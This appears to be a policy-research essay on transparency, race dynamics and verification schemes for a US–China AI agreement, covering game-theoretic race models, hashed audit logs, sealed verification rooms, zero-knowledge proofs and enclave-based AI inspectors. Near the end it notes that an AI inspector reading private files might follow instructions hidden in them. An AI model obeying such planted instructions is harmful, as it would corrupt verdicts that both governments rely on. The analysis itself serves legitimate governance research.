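| Location | Can usually afford it, since it has many sites and most are already known | Has more to fear, since it has fewer sites and outsiders know less about them |
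| Schedule | Gives its rival time to respond to a breakthrough | Gives up less, and badly wants the leader's schedule |
| Capability | Wants to show enough to deter, but not enough to cause alarm | Wants to hide weakness, unless it needs to calm the leader |
| Methods | Has the most to lose | Has less to lose and more to learn |

The claim is most convincing for locations. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of destroying any site it knows about, independently of the others. A laggard that has declared its only two frontier sites has a 36% chance of keeping at least one, while a leader that has declared ten has an 89% chance. Washington would also probably learn more than Beijing from an exchange of complete lists.

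Even so, an attack might erase the leader's advantage, though its AI program would probably survive. In this example, the attack would leave the leader with two sites on average, which is what the laggard had to begin with.

The leader gives away more than the laggard by disclosing its training schedule. If it announces a training run that might produce a breakthrough, the laggard learns how long it has to speed up its own work, demand talks or prepare sabotage. The laggard's schedule is less useful to a leader that expects to stay ahead, but long gaps between runs may show that the laggard is short of chips. Announcing every run also prevents the laggard from surprising anyone.

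It is harder to judge whether a leader benefits from disclosing its capabilities. A leader can deter rivals by showing what its models can do, but proof that it is near a decisive advantage gives them a reason to attack while they can. Even a safety warning can reveal how advanced its project is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory deciding whether to publish evidence that its AI is dangerous. Such evidence turns up more often in advanced projects, so publishing it suggests that the laboratory is further along.

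Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the laboratory's project is advanced, and that tests find a serious danger in 60% of advanced projects and 20% of others. If the laboratory warns of such a danger, the rival should raise its estimate to 75%. It may then speed up, although it has also learned from the warning that rushing is more dangerous than it thought. If the rival does speed up, a laboratory with a large lead loses more than one without, so the developer with the most important warnings may have the strongest reason to withhold them.

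A laggard that admits to being far behind might calm the leader, but it also invites pressure. Writing in The Strategist, an Australian defense-policy publication, Hansen (2014) described how China wanted to show enough of its growing forces to limit suspicion, but not so much that it revealed their weaknesses. That year it let the US defense secretary onto the deck of its aircraft carrier but refused to discuss its nuclear missiles or cyber forces. A Chinese AI laboratory could similarly publish impressive results on tests it chose and refuse a full examination.

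The claim fails most clearly for methods. Suppose the leader has ten times as many chips and its methods are twice as efficient, so it can do 20 times as much useful work. If the two states exchange all their methods, the leader's advantage drops to ten times. The leader might get something in return, because a laggard short of chips has had to learn to use them well, as DeepSeek apparently did. And since some methods work better with more compute, the leader might gain more than the laggard from a shared discovery. But it would have to learn a great deal from the laggard to make up for the advantage it gave up.

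An agreement that covered only locations would favor Washington, while one that exposed methods would favor Beijing. The two states could try a trade in which China declares its data centers and the United States gives warning of large training runs. Each would get what it most wants but give up what it most wants to keep secret, so the trade would not be easy to negotiate.

### Would knowing who is ahead make the race safer?

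Disclosure can also affect how carefully developers work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1.
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score always wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which everyone values at 0.
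- A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

A high *μ* means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. When all teams' capabilities are public, the winner chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. This is just unsafe enough that the second team doesn't find it worthwhile to overtake. If *e* is 1, a lead of 0.9 gives a 10% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 gives a 90% chance.

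When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk. A disaster is then likely only if the winner is weak, which requires every team to be weak. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Teams know nothing, even about themselves | Each team knows only its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
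|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but governments can't stay ignorant, because a state that tests its own models has some idea how good they are. The last two columns show that learning about the rival raises the risk in two rows, makes no difference in one, and lowers it where enmity is moderate and skill matters less.

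These results depend on the assumption that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their model of two states, the chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ))

Here e is the mathematical constant, *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, and *m* is how decisive the race is. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. If *m* is 6, a state ahead by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time and a state ahead by 0.5 wins about 95% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues, where the better performer is certain to win.

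In one example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public reduces the risk of disaster when *m* is below 6 and increases it above that. Public knowledge lets a state that is far behind give up the race, but close rivals also learn that they could win with a little less caution. When luck matters more, cutting corners helps less, and close rivals who know each other's capabilities become much more careful. States that don't know their rivals' capabilities change their behavior more gradually.

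Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive in this sense as researchers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could predict fairly well how long a bomb would take and was spending heavily to get there first. If AI developers became equally confident that one more training run would let AI take over their research, proof that the laggard was close behind could be very dangerous. The same proof should do less harm while breakthroughs remain hard to predict.

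The historical evidence supports the model only loosely. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Sputnik, whose public launch in October 1957 pushed the United States to speed up its own satellite program, and South Africa, which built nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to do the same. Both cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, and Sputnik is better evidence that a visible rival makes a state hurry than that it makes the state careless.

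AI may also be more dangerous than the basic model implies, because the loser can cause a disaster too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this, both states invest less in safety, since neither can prevent a disaster by being careful alone. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of an earlier version of that paper, a wider gap makes the race riskier when hostility is high. Evidence of a large American lead might therefore calm China's leaders if they could accept coming second, but alarm them if they couldn't.

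### Why would a leader agree to give warning?

Daley thinks a US–China agreement to warn each other of large training runs is plausible only if both states expect AI development to continue and neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. Each must also believe that it would lose more in an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise than it could gain by concealing its own work. A leader that expects to turn its lead into permanent dominance has no reason to join, because warning the laggard would give it a chance to stop the leader.

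This seems to contradict Coe and Vaynman's model, in which states can always reach an agreement if monitoring reveals no military secrets, however much a state could gain by cheating. The main difference is that in their model the laggard can pay the leader.

Suppose the benefits of AI are worth 100 in total. Without an agreement, the race wastes 20, the leader expects 75 and the laggard expects 5. Mutual warning reduces the waste to 5, but it also helps the laggard keep up, so the laggard now expects 35 and the leader 60. The leader would refuse those terms. But the laggard gains 30 and the leader loses only 15, so the laggard could pay the leader 20. That would leave the leader with 80 and the laggard with 15, both more than they would expect without an agreement.

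The states in Coe and Vaynman's model can always make a payment like this, but in the agreement Daley describes, the states only exchange warnings. China could in principle also offer trade or political concessions, but it's hard to imagine what would persuade a government to give up a good chance of lasting dominance.

The payments would also have to continue. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that refrains from arming is just as able to arm the next year, so it can threaten to do so if the payments stop. An AI leader may not be able to make a similar threat. If a year of warnings lets the laggard catch up, the laggard no longer needs to pay, and the leader can't get its old position back. A leader that foresees this would want most of the payment in advance. The laggard would then worry that the leader would take the money and stop giving warnings.

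Even offering concessions can weaken a government's bargaining position. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, observes that a government that seems eager for arms control may encourage its rival to demand concessions elsewhere. American officials, for example, would not want to help Russia win in Ukraine in exchange for an agreement. A laggard that asks for warning of breakthroughs also reveals that it fears them.

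A leader might accept an agreement without payment if it feared the technology itself. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to a maximum speed of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. If the better firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Suppose this risk is a constant *λ* per unit of time. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Then:

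- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and they can't sustain a shared slowdown.
- If *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may either race or slow down, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, slowing down is still a stable outcome, but an unconditional race isn't.

With *g* at 0.5, *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. When the danger is high enough, a leader may wait for the other firm to catch up, because it would lose more in a disaster than it gains from being ahead. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, Daley's condition is too strict for a leader that takes the risk of disaster seriously. But a leader that thinks it alone can build the technology safely would still want to stay ahead.

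### What changes when the gap narrows?

As a laggard catches up, the two states' interests in disclosure become more alike. The laggard builds more data centers and has less to fear from declaring them, while the leader has fewer methods that its rival lacks. The leader also has less reason to expect a lasting monopoly, so warning becomes more attractive to it. These changes can make an agreement easier to reach. But Armstrong and colleagues expect the most corner-cutting in close races, so the lack of an agreement can also become more dangerous as the gap narrows.

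With a gap of only a few months, governments may also be unable to tell who is ahead, because developers use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh calculate how large a lead this could hide. If two firms have agreed to advance at the speed of safety research, *g*, measured as a fraction of full speed, and one secretly races for a period *L* before anyone can see the results, it gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). With a six-month delay and *g* at 0.5, the lead equals three months of work at full speed, which is nearly as large as the public gap between the best open and closed models.

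Fudenberg and Koh find that, in the middle range of danger, the firms can sustain a slowdown only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten it by reporting on models before release. They may understate the problem of hidden models, because they assume that an unreleased AI earns nothing and endangers nobody. A real developer could use one to speed up its next round of research.

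But faster detection doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop developing AI but can't start again. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither can count on the other to follow in time. Quicker news makes it safer to stop first, but it also makes it less risky to wait for the rival to stop. When the firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat better monitoring can therefore eliminate an outcome in which both stop early, and much better monitoring can restore it. A modest exchange of information between Washington and Beijing might make each more inclined to wait for the other.

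In a collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty about rivals' progress is the main source of instability before AI reaches human-level ability, and that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed itself leads companies and countries to neglect safety. They are partly worried about different dangers. Better information could prevent a war caused by misjudgment but still encourage two close rivals to neglect safety.

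A leader that thinks it is behind can end up racing harder, as the United States did in the missile race of the late 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping, in Emery-Xu and colleagues' account, that the Americans would give up the race. The US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States responded with a rapid buildup. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviets had 4. The Americans kept building, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000. If the Soviets had disclosed their true count in 1957, the American buildup might have been smaller, but the Americans would also have learned how few missiles they needed to destroy.

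## Can a state prove compliance without exposing itself?

In 1961 the Soviet Union could have told the United States that it had fewer than 40 long-range missiles, without revealing that it had only 4, or where they were. If Washington could have checked this, it would have known that it wasn't behind, and Moscow would have revealed that it was weak but not how weak. An AI agreement could work similarly. The monitor needs the answer to a particular question, such as whether a training run stayed below a limit, and anything else it learns is a risk to the state it is watching.

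### Saying less

The simplest remedies need no new technology, and states could adopt them today.

| What the state does | What this hides | What it still reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only national totals | Which sites matter most, and what each one does | Roughly how much the rival has failed to find |
| Says only that a figure is within an agreed range | The exact figure | A little more with each new range |
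| Reports after a delay | The schedule, while an attacker could still use it | Everything in the report, eventually |
| Reports to the rival in confidence | The details, from terrorists and commercial competitors | The details, to the rival |

Suppose a state declares that it has a million AI chips, and its rival can account for 800,000 at the sites it has found. The rival now knows that another 200,000 are somewhere else and will probably start looking for them. Estimates from satellite images are too rough to give an exact number of missing chips, but a declared total can still suggest that some are at sites the rival hasn't found.

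Totals may also be too vague to be much use. In the June 2026 working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects that knowing a model's total training compute, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to catch covert AI development. Such figures reveal little about which models a state is running or how it uses them.

Ranges can show more precisely whether a state has complied. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes letting a developer prove that a training run met requirements for its size and testing without revealing the exact size or the test results. The two states would have to fix the requirements in advance, because a monitor that could choose a new threshold each time would need only ten yes-or-no answers to identify one number among 1,024 possibilities.

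A state can make a delayed report more credible by committing to it beforehand. Before the training run, it adds some random characters to the schedule and gives its rival a hash of the result, which is a short string computed from the document. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the document, or write a different document with the same hash. The random characters prevent the rival from hashing every plausible date and looking for a match. After the run, the state hands over the schedule and the random characters, and the rival computes the hash again to confirm that the schedule hasn't changed.

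As with any report made after a run, though, the rival gets no warning, and the delay does little to protect algorithmic secrets.

### Checking records in a sealed room

Hashes can also let a monitor check what a data center's chips have been doing without seeing the work. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would record hashes of everything entering and leaving a data center. Cankaya's working paper describes how it could fit into a complete system:

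1. The two states agree on a boundary around a group of AI chips, and make sure that data can cross it only through known cables.
2. Devices on the cables copy the traffic and compute hashes from it. The monitor receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic itself.
3. The operator also keeps a private log of what the chips were doing, including the model, the software and the settings.
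4. Later, the monitor picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed facility inside its own data center.
5. Computers in the facility confirm that the data produces the same hashes. They then repeat the calculation described in the log to see whether they get the same output.
6. They check whether the agreement permitted the work. If all the computers reach the same verdict, they release it to both sides, ideally with nothing else.

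The operator can't swap a record for a harmless fake after learning that the monitor has picked it, because the monitor already has the hash of the real one.

The monitor doesn't have to check very much. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks include at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of the data center's size. If only one in 10,000 is false, the same number of checks has a 27% chance, and the monitor would need about 32,000 checks to reach 96%. Sampling is good at catching a secret project that takes up a noticeable share of a data center's work, but much worse at catching a small one.

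Cankaya thinks moderate odds of detection could be enough to deter cheating, because a government that signs an agreement and then cheats wants to stay undetected, so it has to avoid every layer of monitoring on every attempt. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. This threshold is similar to the minimum level of openness in Coe and Vaynman's model.

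### Whose computers?

Neither government would trust a computer that the other had built. Cankaya would therefore put at least three sets of computers in the sealed facility, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. The sets would run the same checks on different hardware and software, and nothing would leave the facility unless all the results matched.

The devices on the cables would work on a similar principle. A splitter, made of little more than fused strands of glass, would send the operator an exact copy of every signal sent to the monitor. The operator could then compute the hashes itself and confirm that the monitor was receiving nothing else. Inspectors can examine a splitter under a microscope, but they can't check an advanced chip this way, because researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage one by subtly altering its material without changing its layout.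 According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

This system would hide model weights, training data and methods, but it wouldn't hide the data center. The monitor would have to know where the building was, install equipment in it, check the cables and keep track of who went in. The system would therefore suit a leading state worried about its methods much better than a lagging state worried about its few sites.

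Small leaks would also remain. A malicious computer in the sealed room could produce a wrong answer, and the failure would pass one bit to the monitor. Cankaya suggests agreeing on how many such faults to tolerate before investigating. Because the room would contain model weights and customers' data, even a few leaked bits could matter. The operator would also have to store its traffic for as long as the agreement required, creating an archive of its secrets for spies to look for.

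A larger gap is that an operator could cheat by hiding information in the slight differences that rounding can cause between two runs of the same AI model. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a data center with 200,000 chips could smuggle out 40 megabits a second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in under three days. The main solution is to make the calculations exactly repeatable. Some developers have already done this for finished models, apparently without slowing them down much.

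Nobody has yet built and tested the whole system. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built some of the main components to run at that speed. Cankaya's target is for the complete system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

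Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building a data center that both sides had verified. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more cautious about repeating a rival's work in a shared facility. The facility could in principle report only whether the rival's declaration was correct, but in some scenarios the information inside would be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Few governments would send such information to a shared building abroad, which is a good reason to put the sealed room inside the operator's own data center.

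### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

In the sealed room, the monitor's computer handles the operator's secrets, though it shouldn't be able to send them anywhere. With a zero-knowledge proof, it would never receive them. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) defines zero knowledge as being able to check that a claim is correct without learning anything about the hidden data beyond what the claim reveals.

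A simple example shows how this is possible. Ann has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince Ben, who is color-blind, that they are different colors. Ben holds them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ann says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers Ben is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

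Researchers can already produce such proofs for finished AI models of moderate size. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) had correctly processed a text of 2,048 tokens, or word fragments. Sampling could make this slow method practical, since 3,200 checks at that speed would take one chip about a month, or 100 chips about seven hours.

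Proving how a developer trained a model is harder. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a procedure for this. Before the run, the developer publishes hashes of its training data, the model's initial weights and a description of the training process. The monitor then picks random examples from the data, and the developer proves that it has carried out one real training step on them, which ties the hashes to actual work. During the run, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results, while a device installed by the monitor hashes the messages between machines.

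The monitor can then question any step. The developer repeats that step on its own chips and produces a proof that the numbers match the published hashes and follow from the declared calculation. The proof covers only a random sample of the numbers, to reduce the computation required. With 4,605 samples, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the numbers is about one in 10^20, though an error affecting a much smaller share could go undetected.

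The developer could also promise to stay below a compute limit. Each proof would add that step's compute to a running total and confirm that the total was still under the limit. The monitor would learn the limit and the model's number of layers and approximate size, but not its detailed design. For an ordinary model, knowing the number of layers would help a rival very little.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of the cost would come from making the calculations exactly repeatable. They cite an estimate from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that the overhead of existing zero-knowledge methods is about 500,000 times the original computation. The improvement is still only an estimate, since they haven't measured the cost of a complete system.

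Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a usable prototype could be ready in about 36 months, around mid-2029, but they list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest concerns backpropagation, the calculation that works out how to adjust a model after each error. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a model with even a million parameters, and frontier models have hundreds of billions. If such a proof turns out to be impossible in practice, they would have to redesign the whole procedure. The procedure also doesn't yet cover runs spread over several data centers, reinforcement learning, or "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. The researchers acknowledge that the last two are increasingly important to frontier AI.

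Even a perfect proof would cover only declared work. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared chips from their design. As a partial remedy, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests checking that every publicly available model came from a verified training run. This would make it hard for a company to secretly train a model it wanted to sell. But as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes, such checks can't reveal models that a state uses only internally, for example for cyberattacks or disinformation.

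### Could someone neutral check instead?

If both governments completely trusted a third party, it could inspect everything and tell the monitoring government only whether the other had complied. It could use ordinary on-site inspections, which are already deployable but labor-intensive, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The monitoring government would get all the reassurance of a full inspection without learning anything it could use in a war, so the trade-off between transparency and security in Coe and Vaynman's model would disappear.

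A third party would have to keep the secrets safe from two of the world's best intelligence services, and both governments would have to believe that it could. The UN inspectors in Iraq failed on both counts. The monitoring state would also have to accept a clean report from people who couldn't show it their evidence. Daley suggests that a jointly trusted panel could handle sensitive assessments and release its conclusions along with how uncertain they are. But if the governments don't trust the panel to protect their information and describe the results accurately, its conclusions won't reassure them.

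Some designs replace the neutral inspector with a special chip. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes an "enclave", a protected part of a chip that even the computer's owner can't see into. A developer and an outside evaluator could both put their secrets into an enclave and see only the result. The manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip and certifies the signature the chip derives from them, so anyone can confirm that a result came from a genuine enclave. Enclaves already exist, but users have to trust the manufacturer to protect the numbers and certificates. Two of the main manufacturers, Intel and AMD, are American, so Beijing would have to believe that Washington couldn't compel or hack them. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers this much.

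*Agentic Witnessing*, another 2026 proposal, uses an AI model running inside an enclave as the inspector. The inspector reads an organization's private files and answers true-or-false questions about them. Because the number of questions is limited, a dishonest questioner could extract only about 80 bits per session. That is equivalent to ten characters of ordinary text, so nobody could copy a model this way.

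However, a one-bit answer can be valuable if the question is good. A rival that asked whether a developer's new model used a particular method would learn from a "yes" which line of research to pursue. The states would therefore need to agree on the questions as well as their number. The AI inspector might also make mistakes, or follow instructions that someone had hidden in the files. It can send difficult questions to a more capable model, but then some of the data goes to the company that runs that model.

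The third party in Cankaya's sealed room would need less trust than any of these. Its computers would process the secrets but couldn't send anything out unless the other two sets of computers produced the same result. If the room was secure, a dishonest third party could block a verdict but couldn't forge one or leak the secrets. This seems the most promising role for a neutral country, though it would still have to supply computers that didn't share the other sets' weaknesses.

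Nuclear researchers have built simpler equipment on the same principle. CIVET, like the scanner used under the INF Treaty, was meant for answering one question. It used jointly developed software to analyze radiation from a warhead and gave inspectors only a pass or a fail. Governments can also build confidence by testing equipment together before they negotiate. An international group of scientific experts spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 nuclear test ban. Daley thinks AI needs the same kind of work but in much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with separate national or unofficial exercises.

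### Making exposure less dangerous

A state can also accept that its rival will learn something and try to make that knowledge less useful. It can strengthen its data centers against physical and cyber attack, spread its work over more sites, or keep spare chips and copies of its models elsewhere. These are ordinary engineering measures, but they are expensive for facilities that cost billions of dollars.

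If the laggard has two declared sites and its rival has an 80% chance of destroying each one, the chance that at least one survives is 36%. Better protection that reduced the rival's chance to 50% would raise this to 75%. Building two more sites without better protection would raise it to 59%, and doing both would raise it to 94%. All four figures assume that the rival knows every site's address.

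However, protection against attack does not stop a rival from copying a method it has learned about. Dispersal also makes monitoring harder. Every site would need its own boundary, sensors and possibly a sealed room, and Cankaya warns that each additional room is another place where secrets could leak. Sharing one room between sites would mean moving the secret data to it. If a developer split a training run between companies or countries, the monitor would also have to add up the parts. A state that spread out its chips for safety might therefore find it harder to show that it was keeping the agreement.

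This kind of protection would weaken deterrence by sabotage if it worked. Suppose sabotage would delay a bid for dominance by 12 months, and rivals need six months to catch up or organize a response. The threat of sabotage then has some deterrent value. If the state has enough spare chips to recover in three months, its rivals can still damage its data center but can no longer stop the bid. Supporters of MAIM would see this as a serious loss, and have already warned that a rival might attack before the protection was finished.

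As a compromise, a state could protect copies of finished models and the computers that serve customers, while leaving the largest training clusters easier to interrupt. A rival could still stop a new project but would gain less by attacking the rest of the economy. But the same chips can both train models and serve customers, so the state could move a forbidden training run into the protected buildings, and monitors would have to check those buildings too.

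In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state can safely allow more inspection if hardening cancels out the military value of what inspectors learn. This is the opposite of the effect that supporters of MAIM fear. Hardening is therefore most useful when monitoring reassures the rival, and most dangerous when the rival relies on its ability to attack. It would make sense for a state to agree on monitoring first, then harden its data centers while its rival watches.

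### India and Pakistan's annual lists

Rivals can also promise not to attack each other's declared sites. India and Pakistan signed such an agreement about their nuclear facilities on December 31, 1988, and it came into force in January 1991. NTI, an American organization that works to reduce nuclear threats, summarizes the terms in *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*. Neither country may carry out, encourage or take part in any action meant to damage the other's nuclear facilities. Each must give the other the latitude and longitude of its facilities by January 1 every year and report any changes, but it doesn't have to disclose what it does there.

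India and Pakistan have kept exchanging lists of their nuclear installations through several crises. On January 1, 2026, they swapped lists for the 35th year in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes officials handing the lists to diplomats in Islamabad and New Delhi at the same time. RNA Media's *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations List Under 1988 Pact Despite Frozen Ties* (2026) reported that the exchange took place even though relations had been frozen since four days of fighting in May 2025.

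This is good evidence that two enemies can keep telling each other where sensitive sites are, but weaker evidence that the promise has prevented attacks, because both countries have nuclear weapons and other strong reasons not to bomb a reactor. The lists also reveal relatively little, since a large reactor is hard to hide and the agreement doesn't require any details of the work.

NTI notes that each country has questioned whether the other's list is complete, that the definition of a facility is unclear, and that the agreement has no way of checking compliance. The agreement has probably survived anyway because it doesn't depend on complete lists. A country that leaves out a facility mainly gives up the promised protection for it, which is a reason to declare it. A limit on AI training would depend on complete lists, because one undeclared data center could be enough to violate it. A similar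 pact for AI could make declarations safer, but it couldn't show that they were complete.

An agreement not to attack AI data centers might also be harder to negotiate than one protecting nuclear facilities. The additional protocols to the Geneva Conventions forbid attacks on nuclear power stations that could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses, and India and Pakistan extended that idea in a bilateral agreement. Destroying a data center, however, would not spread radiation. India has repeatedly proposed extending the agreement to civilian and economic targets, which would be a closer precedent for AI data centers, but Pakistan has always refused.

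The United States and China would also have to decide whether the promise covered data centers that did military work, as many do. If it did, each would be giving up valuable targets in a war. If it didn't, they would need to find out which sites were purely civilian, which would again require inspections. The promise would also rule out the sabotage that MAIM depends on, unless it made an exception for sites that had clearly violated an agreement. Either government might then suspect that the other would invent a violation when it wanted to attack.

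### Daley's feedback loop

All these remedies have to cope with a feedback loop Daley describes: fear of spying limits access, limited access leaves doubt, doubt leads to new demands, and the demands renew the fear. Domestic politics can strengthen the loop, because politicians and officials who must approve the agreement can point to any remaining uncertainty and insist on stronger proof. Daley expects better analysis and better training methods to speed up the loop.

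Ordinary technical faults could also force a state to reveal more. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Suppose a monitor makes 3,200 checks a day and harmless errors cause one check in 100,000 to fail. The monitor would get about 12 false alarms a year. A mismatched hash doesn't show whether someone cheated or a chip malfunctioned, so the state would have to disclose more to show that it had complied. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to test the system for typical errors and agree in advance on how to investigate a failed check.

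Daley's main requirement for slowing the loop is "filterability". Evidence about compliance has to be kept separate, technically and institutionally, from everything else a monitor might learn, and the inspected state has to be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Inspectors' promises to ignore the rest would not be enough. The designers would have to specify the kind of adversary they assumed, limit how long the monitor could keep data, and test what could leak through repeated queries or by combining the answers with other information.

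Daley doesn't think anyone has shown that frontier compute can be monitored in this way against a hostile state. Recent work has demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but in Daley's view this doesn't show that a whole agreement could be filtered. A state's intelligence service could also combine the official reports with whatever it had learned elsewhere.

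Some of the remedies slow the loop more than others. Reporting only totals, or reporting after a delay, reduces the fear of spying but increases doubt about compliance, so the monitor may soon ask for more. Hardening facilities and promising not to attack them make leaks less dangerous, which could let a state tolerate closer monitoring, but they don't reduce the rival's doubts. A neutral inspector could reduce both the fear and the doubt if the two governments trusted it, but might worsen both if they stopped trusting it.

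Random checks in a sealed room look best suited to this, if engineers can make them work. The operator would see everything sent to the monitor, which is much of what filterability requires. The monitor could respond to political pressure without asking for a new kind of access. If opponents insisted on a 99.9% chance of finding a false record instead of 96%, the monitor could increase the number of checks from 3,200 to about 6,900 and still receive only verdicts. It could also recheck old records with better software if the operator had kept them.

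Daley also wants both sides to jointly test possible ways of cheating, using agreed assumptions, disclosed funding and independent replication. This would make it harder for opponents of monitoring to present every imaginable trick as proof that it can't work. But neither joint tests nor additional checks would settle a government's suspicion that its rival had an undeclared data center. That government would still want a complete list of sites, including the ones its rival was most afraid to reveal.
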